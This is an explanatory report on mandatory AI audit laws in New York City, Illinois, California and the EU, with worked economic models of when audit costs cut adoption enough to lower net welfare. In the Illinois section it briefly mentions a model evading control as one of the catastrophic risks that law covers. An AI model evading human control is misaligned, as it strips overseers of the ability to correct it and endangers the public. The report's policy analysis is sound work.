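# When mandatory AI audits reduce adoption enough to lower net welfare

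## What is a mandatory AI audit, and who has to have one?

A mandatory AI audit is a legally required examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against set criteria. Legislators have required audits for different reasons. New York City acted in 2021 out of concern that hiring software discriminates. Illinois acted in 2026 to guard against catastrophes involving the most capable models. The European Union has extended to AI the kind of pre-sale check it already applies to medical devices, lifts and toys. An audit can uncover a dangerous or unfair system before it hurts many people. It also takes money and time, so a company may decide not to offer or use the system.

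### Developers, deployers and net welfare

Suppose a software company builds a program that scores job applicants from their résumés, and a chain of shops uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The software company is the *developer*. The chain is the *deployer*, meaning the firm or agency that uses a system on other people. *Adoption* means that the chain starts using the program and keeps using it, which requires the developer to offer it. If the program marks down qualified applicants for a gap in employment, and most of those marked down are mothers, they suffer an *external harm*, meaning a harm to people outside the transaction that neither company has to count among its costs.

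*Net welfare* is the value of the system to its users and sellers, minus external harm and compliance costs, which include the auditor's fee, staff time and any delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that the program is worth $50,000 a year to the chain and the developer together, and does $20,000 of harm to applicants. Net welfare is then $30,000. An audit that costs $8,000 and leads the developer to remove half the harm raises net welfare to $32,000. If the chain gives up the program instead, the value and the harm both disappear, and society is $30,000 worse off. But if the harm were $70,000, giving up the program would raise net welfare by $20,000. Whether a fall in adoption lowers net welfare therefore depends on which uses stop.

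### What an auditor examines

Some audits test how a model behaves. The auditor gives it questions and tasks and records what it does, for example whether it offers useful help to someone trying to make a weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a US advocacy group, warns that evaluations often fail to measure what the assessor intends, and that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system after its release.

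An auditor can also examine the outcomes of a tool in use. For the résumé program, the auditor would collect records of past applicants and compare the outcomes for different groups. If the program passes 40% of men and 30% of women to the interview stage, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor needs good records for this but doesn't need to see how the program works. The ratio doesn't measure whether the people with high scores turn out to be good at the job.

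Third, an auditor can examine the developer's safety procedures by reading internal documents, checking who has authority over what, and comparing the company's conduct with its written commitments. A developer can pass by following a weak plan, so a clean report on procedures is only indirect evidence about the model.

In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the developer and the deployer. In a self-assessment, the developer checks its own work, which is cheaper and avoids exposing trade secrets, but means the developer is judging a product it wants to sell. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information, such as test results or a safety plan, but doesn't require anyone to verify it. Licensing is stricter than any of these because the company may not act until an authority gives permission. An audit can inform a licensing decision, but many audit laws don't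 make permission depend on the result.

Supporters often compare AI auditors with accountants. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, cites Arthur Andersen in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as proof that auditors have a reputation to lose. The accounting firm collapsed after signing off on the books of the energy company Enron. The comparison with accountants fits procedural audits best. Accountants follow detailed, settled rules, whereas the AI framework that the Coalition names as the only generally recognized one, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary.

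### The laws as of December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) confirms this in a comparison of eight jurisdictions current to August. States and cities supply many of the binding rules.

| Law | Who is covered | What gets examined | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies using automated tools for hiring or promotion | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity; independent auditor | Within the year before use; enforcement began 5 July 2023 | Up to $500 at first, then $500 to $1,500 per violation |
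| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with safety-framework and transparency duties; independent auditor | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state designation | The auditor's expertise and independence | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or loss of designation |
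| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting audits tied to state law | The auditor's registration, independence and reporting | From 1 January 2029 | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Developers of systems for hiring, education, essential services and similar uses | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight; mostly self-assessment | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
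| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Makers of products such as medical devices | The same requirements, within the product's existing assessment | Before sale, from 2 August 2028 | As above |
| Federal bills | Frontier developers | Government evaluations; in one bill, approval before release | Not law | Power to block dangerous models |

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is the only law in the table that already requires audits. It covers software whose score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates in advance. The city set no minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a poor result remains lawful under the law, although ordinary discrimination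 law still applies. The fines are small, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so they can add up where the city enforces them.

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, counts it as the third state law to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's. The note says the Illinois act goes significantly further than those two by adding a yearly outside audit. Under the earlier model, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers assess themselves and disclose the results. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators removed it after months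 of heavy industry influence.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk that explains how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards follow, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages its own internal use of them. A risk is "catastrophic" if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident that involves weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading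 control. The definition does not cover discrimination by a résumé program, however widespread.

The auditor checks compliance with those duties and does not judge whether the model is safe. The framework must describe the developer's approach to outside testing, and the published report on each new model must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but the act sets no minimum amount of such testing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, though the developer can insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

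The law does not require a good audit result before a developer can release a model. A separate registration requirement bars large frontier developers from operating in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. Only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties, and the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply. A company of that size may well be more motivated by the embarrassment of a published finding than by the fine.

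**California.** The two AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 do not require developers or deployers to have an audit. Under section 8898.4 of the enacted text, which the legislative tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), nothing in the chapter obliges anyone to hire a verification body or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. Press accounts have been misleading on this point. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* implies a mandate in its headline, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) correctly describes a framework but then refers to "new audit requirements".

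SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. Its companion bill regulates auditors more broadly. From 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at the same company during the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they could not assess. Licensed accountants can meet many of these rules by following their profession's standards.

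An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to volunteer for certification. If someone sued over injury or property damage, a developer whose system was certified would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. California has therefore regulated the supply of audits and left demand to customers, insurers, courts and any later mandate. Virginia has so far only directed a legislative commission, through HB 797, to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a bill, according to the Transparency Coalition.

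The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a high-risk system (a "provider" in the Act's language) to show that the system meets the legal requirements before selling it. This procedure is called a *conformity assessment*. Developers of hiring software carry out the assessment themselves. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need an outside check. A résumé-screening program sold in both the EU and New York would need a broad self-assessment in the EU, covering everything from training data to human oversight, and a narrow independent audit in New York.

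The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of a year. In the regulation's recitals, lawmakers explain that technical standards and member states' assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recitals don't measure lost adoption, but it is notable that the institutions that wrote the original timetable acknowledged these problems.

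The amendments also reduce the duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, under which small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified documentation form. A notified body that already examines a product under existing safety law can check the AI requirements in the same procedure. AI that serves only convenience or performance, and whose failure would not endanger anyone, no longer counts as a safety component.

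**Federal bills.** *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which amounts to licensing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have preempted other state law, as George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center noted. Under the Illinois act,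 a developer can comply by following equivalent federal rules, provided that they also include independent audits.

### A few developers, or thousands of deployers

The Illinois rule applies to a handful of companies, and each can spread the cost of a yearly audit over so many customers that subscription prices should barely change. The law may also require little that these companies don't already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while those mirroring industry practice had passed. However, if an audit rule did lead a frontier developer to withhold or delay a model, every firm that builds on that model would lose it at once. The loss would also extend beyond Illinois, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever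 their customers are.

New York's rule works on a different scale because it puts the duty on each employer. A small shop that saves $3,000 a year with the résumé program will not pay $8,000 for an audit. It will go back to reading résumés by hand, and no regulator will see it happen. The shops that stop using the program will be those that gain the least from it, not necessarily those where it does the most harm. City rules reduce this problem by letting several employers rely on one audit that uses pooled data, as long as each contributes its own records or has never used the program before. Ten shops sharing the $8,000 would pay $800 each, and the program would again be worth using.

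The European duty falls on the developer, so one assessment can serve all of its customers. But there are many more developers of high-risk systems than of frontier models, and many of them are small. A European developer cannot lawfully sell its system until it has completed the assessment, and where a notified body is required, a shortage of assessors also delays the sale. In Illinois, a developer that misses its yearly audit faces a fine, but its model stays on the market.

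## When does an audit requirement lower welfare?

An audit requirement divides a system's existing users into three groups. Some keep using the system after it is audited. Some stop because the price has gone up or the developer has withdrawn the product. Others switch to an unaudited system. The requirement lowers net welfare if the total losses across all three groups exceed the total gains.

For people who continue, the law adds compliance costs (C) and removes some of the external harm (S, for safety). When people stop, society loses the private value of their use (L) but also avoids the harm that this use was doing (D). For people who move to an unaudited system, X is the extra net harm, meaning any increase in harm to outsiders plus whatever value the users lose by switching to something that suits them less well. The change in welfare is then

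(S − C) + (D − L) − X

and the requirement lowers welfare when

**C + L + X > S + D.**

Fines and taxes don't appear in the condition because the money goes to someone else who can spend it, but an auditor's fee does, because it pays for skilled work that could have gone to another purpose. L can be smaller than willingness to pay suggests. If a shop wrongly believes that its résumé program picks good workers, it loses nothing by giving the program up. And if an audit reassures buyers, adoption may rise, which brings new value and new harm.

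### A cost on every use

Suppose the potential users of a program value it at anything from $0 to $100 a year, spread evenly, after the ordinary costs of providing it. Each user's use does $30 of harm a year to outsiders. Without an audit, everyone uses the program, the average value is $50, and welfare is $20 a year per potential user.

Now a law requires an audit that adds $20 to the cost of each use and halves the harm. The price rises by $20, and everyone who values the program at less than the new price stops using it.

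| | Share of potential users | Amount for each of them | Average over all potential users |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, compliance cost | 80% | $20 | $16 |
| L, value of use that stops | 20% | $10 | $2 |
| S, harm removed from continuing use | 80% | $15 | $12 |
| D, harm avoided because use stopped | 20% | $30 | $6 |

The costs and benefits both come to $18 per potential user, so welfare stays at $20. One in five users has left. They valued the program at $10 on average but did $30 of harm each, so their departure gains society $4 per potential user. Auditing the users who stayed loses the same amount, because it costs $16 per potential user and prevents only $12 of harm.

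Lower adoption raises welfare here because users ignore the harm they do to others. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar result for cybersecurity, using a model in which a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. When a breach also hurts outsiders, the firm doesn't bear the full loss, so it may deploy more AI than is best for society. If a regulator can control only deployment and the firm still chooses its own defences, more of the correction has to come from reducing deployment.

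An audit isn't necessarily a sensible way to discourage low-value use. A $20 tax on each use would drive away the same people without using up $16 of auditors' and engineers' time. The tax would raise welfare to $24 without making the program safer. To justify its cost, an audit has to remove enough harm from the use that continues.

How much an audit may cost before it lowers welfare therefore depends on how well it works. If it costs *c* dollars per use and removes a share *s* of the harm, welfare per potential user is

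(100 − c)² / 200 − 0.3 × (1 − s) × (100 − c).

The first term is the value that remains after the audit cost and the second is the remaining harm. Setting the total equal to the original $20 gives the highest cost at which the audit does not lower welfare:

| Share of harm removed | Highest break-even cost per use |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 25% | $10.37 |
| 50% | $20.00 |
| 75% | $28.81 |
| All | $36.75 |

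Even a perfect audit lowers welfare if it costs more than about $36.75 per use. This threshold is higher than the $30 of harm the audit prevents per use because the price rise also eliminates some use that was worth less than the harm it did. An audit that prevents no harm lowers welfare at any positive cost.

These figures all assume that people who give up the audited program use nothing in its place. Suppose an unaudited program is available at the old price, half as useful as the original and just as harmful. Nobody wanted it before the law. After the law, a person who values the original at $30 gets $10 from it after paying for the audit, and $15 from the unaudited program. Everyone who values the original at less than $40 switches to the unaudited program. If the audit still costs $20 and halves the harm, welfare falls from $20 to $13. Their use is worth $4 less per potential user (X)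 and does as much harm as before. The unaudited program lowers welfare even though it is no more dangerous than the original was, and some of the people who switch would otherwise have paid for the audit. How many people would actually switch is an empirical question.

### A cost that removes a whole product

A cost per use fits New York City's rule fairly well, since each employer has to arrange an audit or share one. But a developer that must pay for a single assessment before selling anything pays the same fee whether it has a hundred customers or a million.

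Suppose a firm earns $250,000 a year from a specialised program with 10,000 users. Each user gains $60 a year beyond what they pay, and each user's activity does $15 of harm a year. The firm and its users together gain $850,000 a year, and subtracting the $150,000 of harm leaves a net welfare gain of $700,000. If the law requires an audit costing $300,000 a year, the firm would lose $50,000 a year by staying in the market, so it leaves and society loses the $700,000 annual gain.

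The firm cannot solve the problem by raising its price. It was already charging the most profitable price, and a fee that doesn't vary with the number of customers doesn't change which price that is. The users would give up part of their $600,000 to keep the program, but a higher price would drive away enough customers to reduce the firm's profit.

In the per-use example, a small rise in the audit cost drives away a few people who hardly valued the program. Here the loss comes all at once. Suppose the audit would remove half the harm. With a fee of $249,000, the firm stays and welfare is $526,000. With a fee of $251,000, it leaves and welfare from the program is zero. C is also zero in the second case, because a firm that leaves never pays for an audit, so a survey of compliance spending would not show the loss.

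Paul Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, built a general argument on cases of this kind, starting with a bridge example from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. A foreign company will build the bridge if the tolls cover the fixed cost. A tax on toll revenue doesn't change which toll earns the most, so a moderate tax reduces the company's profit without affecting travellers. If the tax is high enough to make the bridge unprofitable, the company doesn't build it, and travellers lose everything they would have gained from crossing. Romer included bureaucratic regulation among the burdens that can work like the tax. He cited a 1983 test in Peru in which four university students needed 289 days of full-time work to get the 11 permits for a small garment workshop.

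To see how large such losses could be, Romer modelled a country that imports many kinds of equipment. Each foreign supplier has to pay a fixed cost to enter the market, for example to set up a repair network. He then compared the effects of an unexpected and an expected tariff *t*. If the suppliers have already entered and the range of equipment stays the same, the country loses a share *t*² of its income, which is 1% for a 10% tariff. If suppliers expect the tariff and some never enter, the loss is 2*t* − 2*t*³ + *t*⁴, or 19.81% for the same tariff. At 25%, the two losses are about 6% and 47%.

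The difference arises because every type of equipment in Romer's model contributes the same amount to the economy, and the types that disappear are those with the highest entry costs, not the least useful ones. An audit fee can similarly remove products with too little revenue to cover it, even though a program with few customers may be worth a great deal to each of them.

A company might survive if it could charge more to the customers who value its product most, and software companies often charge different prices. Romer argued that this helps less than one would expect when the buyers are competing firms. Competition passes the gains from a better tool on to workers or customers, leaving the firms no extra profit to pay the supplier. If every shop in a city saves time with the résumé program and cuts its prices, the shoppers benefit, but the developer can't charge them for that benefit.

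Romer's percentages don't carry over to AI audits. He wrote that his model overstates the losses by making demand too sensitive to price, and may understate them by leaving out how different kinds of equipment make each other more useful. He also called the calculation an example, not a general proof. More importantly for audits, the equipment in his model does no external harm, so its absence is always a loss. If the program above did more than $85 of harm per user, its disappearance would raise welfare. The loss is also smaller where a good substitute exists. If each user could switch to an audited rival that gave them $50 of benefit instead of $60, users would lose $100,000 instead of $600,000. The rival would also pick up some of the profit, although its product might do harm too.

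### Who gives up the system

The effect of losing the users who value the program least depends on how much harm they do. In the first example everyone did the same harm, so these were the best users to lose. Suppose instead that the fifth of users with the lowest values do no harm and the rest do $37.50 each, with the same values, the same $20 audit and the same average harm of $30. The audit then drives away only harmless people, and welfare falls from $20 to $17. If the lowest fifth do all the harm, at $150 each, the same audit raises welfare to $32 solely by pricing them out, since the remaining users had no harm to remove.

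A fee falls equally on careful and careless users, but a regulator can also use audits to impose penalties that depend on what the auditor finds. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) studies this for online advertising, where an advertiser can win space with a misleading ad by offering the most money. If audits are accurate and there is space for everyone, the best penalty equals the harm an ad does. Advertisers then leave exactly when their ads would do more harm than the space is worth to them.

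Inaccurate audits can drive out beneficial firms before harmful ones. In one of the paper's examples, a small firm gains 1 from advertising a good product and benefits other people by 1, while a large firm gains 2 and harms other people by 3. The auditor examines one advertiser in ten, and penalises the harmful firm in 50% of its audits and the beneficial firm in 40%. The beneficial firm therefore expects to pay 4% of the penalty each time it advertises, and stops once the penalty passes 25. The harmful firm expects to pay 5%, but it gains twice as much from advertising, so it stays until the penalty passes 40. Any penalty between 25 and 40 removes only the beneficial firm.

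To remove the harmful firm first, the auditor would have to penalise it more than twice as often as the beneficial one. In general, the ratio of the harmful firm's penalty rate to the beneficial firm's must exceed the ratio of their potential gains. A flat audit fee is worse at this than either of these audits. Both firms pay the same amount, so the one with less to gain always leaves first, however much harm the other does.

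Parker and colleagues simulated ad auctions using about 11,850 posts from the social network X, with users' fact-checking notes as a rough measure of harm. With their baseline estimate of harm, auditing all bidders raised welfare by about $20 a month for each winning ad, and auditing only the winners raised it by $52. But the simulated penalties depend on each ad's true harm, and the results do not subtract the cost of auditing, so they show only that accurate and nearly free audits would help. Whether AI audits would remove the right systems depends on their error rates in practice.

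Even a regulator with plenty of data may be unable to keep every good developer and deter every bad one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a rule can do both, if the regulator can only observe how a system behaves and the developer must pay a fee to enter the market. They proved that it is possible only if mixing failing systems can never produce a passing one. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.)

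Many sensible requirements don't meet this condition. Suppose a résumé program must be at least 75% accurate for men and at least 75% for women. One program scores 95% for men and 65% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail. A developer that sends each résumé to one of the two at random will score 80% for both groups and pass, without improving either program. If the regulator tightens the rule to stop this, it will also exclude an honest developer whose single program scores 80% for everyone, because the results look the same. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists usually have this problem, since a system fails by missing any one item. A regulator can avoid it by testing a weighted average of the groups' scores, but a high average can hide a poor result for one group.

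Their theorem concerns which developers comply, and these are not necessarily the ones that add to welfare. It also assumes that a compliant developer can earn enough under its licence to cover the entry fee. The firm with $250,000 in earnings and a $300,000 audit would still leave, however well its program scored.

### How developers respond

So far we have assumed that the audit removes a fixed share of the harm. In practice, how much harm remains depends on how developers respond to the rule, and they may do less to prevent harm than they did before.

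*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as hiring. Both invest in safety because customers pay more for a safer product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either.

The following invented figures fit their equations. Each company earns $1 million for every point of safety in the final product. Adding *x* points costs a company *x*² million dollars, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds half a point, giving the product a safety level of 1. Suppose the law then requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to deliver at least 0.8. The general developer can stop investing because the specialist must make up the difference, and its profit rises from $750,000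 to $800,000. The specialist adds the full 0.8 and its profit falls from $750,000 to $160,000, which is still better than leaving. The product's safety has fallen from 1 to 0.8, and S is negative.

This result depends on the minimum being weak and on who has to meet it. If the law also requires half a point from the general developer, safety returns to 1. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. An audit rule without a minimum standard, like New York City's, doesn't guarantee the general developer that someone else will do the work, so the model is more relevant to rules that require whoever adapts a system to bring it up to a set level.

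Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach a more favourable conclusion about strong audits. In their model, the company selling an AI system (the vendor) decides how easy the system is to inspect and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer watches for problems after adopting the system, but watches less if switching vendors would be expensive, because it could do little about what it found. The vendor then has a reason to produce the documents buyers ask for while doing little to reduce harm. An independent audit with real access prevents this, because the vendor can no longer lower its risk of being caught by limiting what others can see.

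In the paper's numerical example, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. With no independent audit and high switching costs, the vendor reduces this chance to 37%. A strong enough audit reduces it to zero, whatever the switching costs. In the model, more independent auditing always raises welfare as long as harm reduction is below its best level.

However, Burnat and Davidson define welfare "conditional on adoption", as the value of a system in use minus the expected harm and the costs of preventing it. In terms of the condition above, they weigh S against part of C and leave out L, D and the cost of running the audit programme. In a separate remark, they give the benefit a vendor needs from a sale to stay in the market, which makes it possible to work out what happens if some vendors leave.

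In dollars, suppose that a harmful incident costs $100,000 and that each system is worth $100,000 to its deployer. The other figures follow from the numerical example:

| | No independent audit | Strong independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $37,200 | $0 |
| Cost of preventing harm, including monitoring | $4,600 | $20,000 |
| Welfare per system in use | $58,200 | $80,000 |
| Benefit a vendor needs in order to stay | $12,200 | $20,000 |

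The audit adds about $21,800 to welfare for each system that stays in use. But a vendor that earns between $12,200 and $20,000 from a sale will now leave, and society loses the $58,200 that its system was contributing. If more than about 27% of systems disappear, the audit requirement lowers net welfare. If each system is worth $200,000, the limit falls to about 12%, because society loses more when a system disappears. A system worth less than about $41,800 was doing more harm than good, so welfare rises when its vendor leaves. Charging vendors for the audit would raise the amount they need to earn from a sale and cause more of them to leave.

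Burnat and Davidson present their example as an illustration and did not fit it to data, so these percentages are not estimates for actual markets. The example does show why a result about systems that remain in use is not enough to determine whether an audit law raises welfare. The answer also depends on how many vendors have earnings close to the limit.

### Rare disasters

The harm in these examples occurs regularly enough to average over many uses. The Illinois law concerns disasters that may not happen in a given decade but would do enormous harm if they did. The condition still applies if harm per use is replaced with expected harm, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would cause.

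Suppose that frontier models have a 0.5% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar loss, and that audits reduce the chance to 0.4%. The expected loss falls from $5 billion a year to $4 billion, so the audits are worth $1 billion a year. If five developers each spend $20 million a year on them, the total cost is $100 million. The audits would pay for themselves even if they lowered the chance by only 0.01 percentage points. People also tend to pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance, and counting this would make the audits more valuable.

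The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. For a loss of $1 billion, the Illinois threshold for property damage, the same fall from 0.5% to 0.4% is worth only $1 million a year, far less than the audits would cost. The case for auditing frontier developers on these grounds therefore depends mostly on disasters much larger than that threshold.

The conclusion also depends on audits not delaying useful models for long. If a new model is worth $50 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces, each week of delay costs them nearly $1 billion. One week of delay a year would cancel almost all the benefit of the lower risk. This cost should be small in Illinois, where a release doesn't have to wait for the audit. It would matter much more under a law that requires approval before release, although a longer check might also prevent more disasters.

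Nobody can confirm the 0.5% or the 0.4% by counting disasters. They correspond to one disaster every 200 years and one every 250 years on average, and centuries of records would not reliably tell them apart. Audits might also raise the risk. If a clean audit report led a developer or its customers to take fewer precautions, and the yearly chance rose from 0.5% to 0.55%, the audits would add $500 million a year in expected harm, on top of the auditors' fees.

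## What do audits cost, and do they favour large firms?

The auditor's fee may be one of the smaller costs of an audit requirement. Before the auditor starts, the company's staff have to find records, document how the system works and decide which rules apply to it. If the auditor finds a problem, engineers have to fix it. The product may stay off the market in the meantime. The company also has to show outsiders material it would rather keep secret. Published estimates mostly count staff time.

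### What an audited company pays for

| Cost | Is it fixed? | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Yes, if one audit covers all customers | A complex system, or a shortage of auditors |
| Preparation and documentation | Mostly, and lower after the first year | Many systems, or several laws with different forms |
| Engineering changes | A one-off repair is fixed, but monitoring and human review grow with use | A system far below the required standard |
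| Delay | No, the loss grows with the number of people waiting | Slow auditors, or a ban on selling before assessment |
| Exposure of secrets | Fixed for each audit | Valuable secrets, or many outsiders with access |

Whether the audit fee is fixed depends on whom the law covers. A European developer pays a fixed fee, but New York City's law applies to employers, so total fees there rise with the number of employers.

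Unlike the other costs of an audit, engineering changes also reduce harm. If a developer spends $50,000 correcting a bias it would otherwise have ignored, the $50,000 counts towards C in the welfare condition and the harm prevented counts towards S. A low repair bill could mean that the system was already safe or that the auditor missed something.

Leaked secrets are the hardest audit cost to estimate. If an audit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a technique worth $1 billion to the developer, the expected loss is $1 million, which could easily exceed the audit fee. Part of that loss would be a competitor's gain, so society would lose less than the developer, unless the leak helped someone misuse a dangerous model.

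### Estimates for everyday systems

The best-known European figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, produced for the European Commission three years before the AI Act became law. They estimated that for a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, meeting the proposed requirements would cost another €29,277, or about 17%. More than 60% of this was for human oversight and for making the system accurate and robust.

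The 17% applies to a developer that would otherwise do none of this work. The Commission's impact assessment accounted for work that developers would do anyway, and estimated costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The same law can therefore add very different costs for different developers, depending on how much of the work they already do.

The Act also requires a quality-management system: written procedures for how a company designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company with 50 high-risk systems could spread the set-up cost across them, at €3,900 to €6,600 each, while a start-up with one product would pay the full amount for that product.

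The start-ups in an early survey seem to have had this larger bill in mind. *EU AI Act*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, summarises answers from more than 100 European AI start-ups. About half expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000, and 19% expected to pay more. A third or more of their systems looked likely to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. The start-ups had an interest in lighter rules, and they were giving expectations about a draft law, before lawmakers introduced the simplified documentation form for smaller firms.

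California has more recent official estimates for rules under its consumer privacy law. The rules require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must also notify people and let them opt out. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, analysed the figures in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Economists working for the state had estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours of staff time in the first year, or $6,768 per business at an average of $56.40 an hour. Complying with the automated-decision rules would take programmers 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810. In later years, each cost would fall to between 15% and 30% of the first-year figure.

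These amounts cover assessments, notices and software changes by the company's own employees, but not an outside audit. The most expensive part of the same package was a separate requirement for cybersecurity audits, which the state's economists expected to cost $2.0 billion across all businesses in the first year. They expected the automated-decision rules to cost $835 million and the risk assessments $207 million. The rules don't all cover the same number of businesses, so the totals can't show how much more an audit costs each one.

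Rinehart thinks the official figures are too low, and one of his reasons is persuasive. Many small businesses have no compliance staff or spare programmers and would have to hire contractors. At $148 an hour, the rate he found for cybersecurity consultants, the 120-hour assessment would cost $17,760. He also found a market rate of $395 an hour for the programming work, which would raise the cost of the automated-decision rules to between $94,800 and $142,200. But he considers it extreme to assume every business would pay such rates.

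Rinehart's other evidence is weaker. He asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would. For the first-year risk assessment, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, a range that includes the official estimate of 120. The models had no records of businesses doing the work and were trained on much of the same text, so agreement between them adds little. The official method is not much more reliable. The state's economists took the risk-assessment hours from conversations with industry and based the automated-decision hours partly on their own judgement. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that some federal paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low.

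His ten-year totals for both the risk assessments and the automated-decision rules are about ten times too high. For the risk assessments at official rates, he gives $4 billion to $7 billion, but a first-year cost of $207 million followed by nine years at $31 million to $62 million a year comes to less than $0.8 billion, even before discounting.

California's AB 1018 is a closer match for an audit law. Starting in 2030, it would require outside audits of systems that make important decisions about people. It was still awaiting a Senate vote in July 2026, according to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) collects cost estimates from state bodies that would have to comply. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to pay $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards. The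 State Water Board warned that the bill's definition might cover Excel workbooks. Such estimates depend heavily on how broadly each body reads the bill, and a public body has little reason to give a low figure if it may later need the money.

Rinehart again used language models to estimate costs for private companies. The highest first-year estimate for a developer was $132,000, from Claude. In Claude's estimates, developers' yearly costs also nearly doubled once audits began. Google's Gemini gave no price for the audits, on the grounds that the time needed was too variable. Here too the ten-year totals, mostly $2 million to $6 million per firm, are hard to reconcile with the yearly figures, because ten years at $132,000 would come to about $1.3 million.

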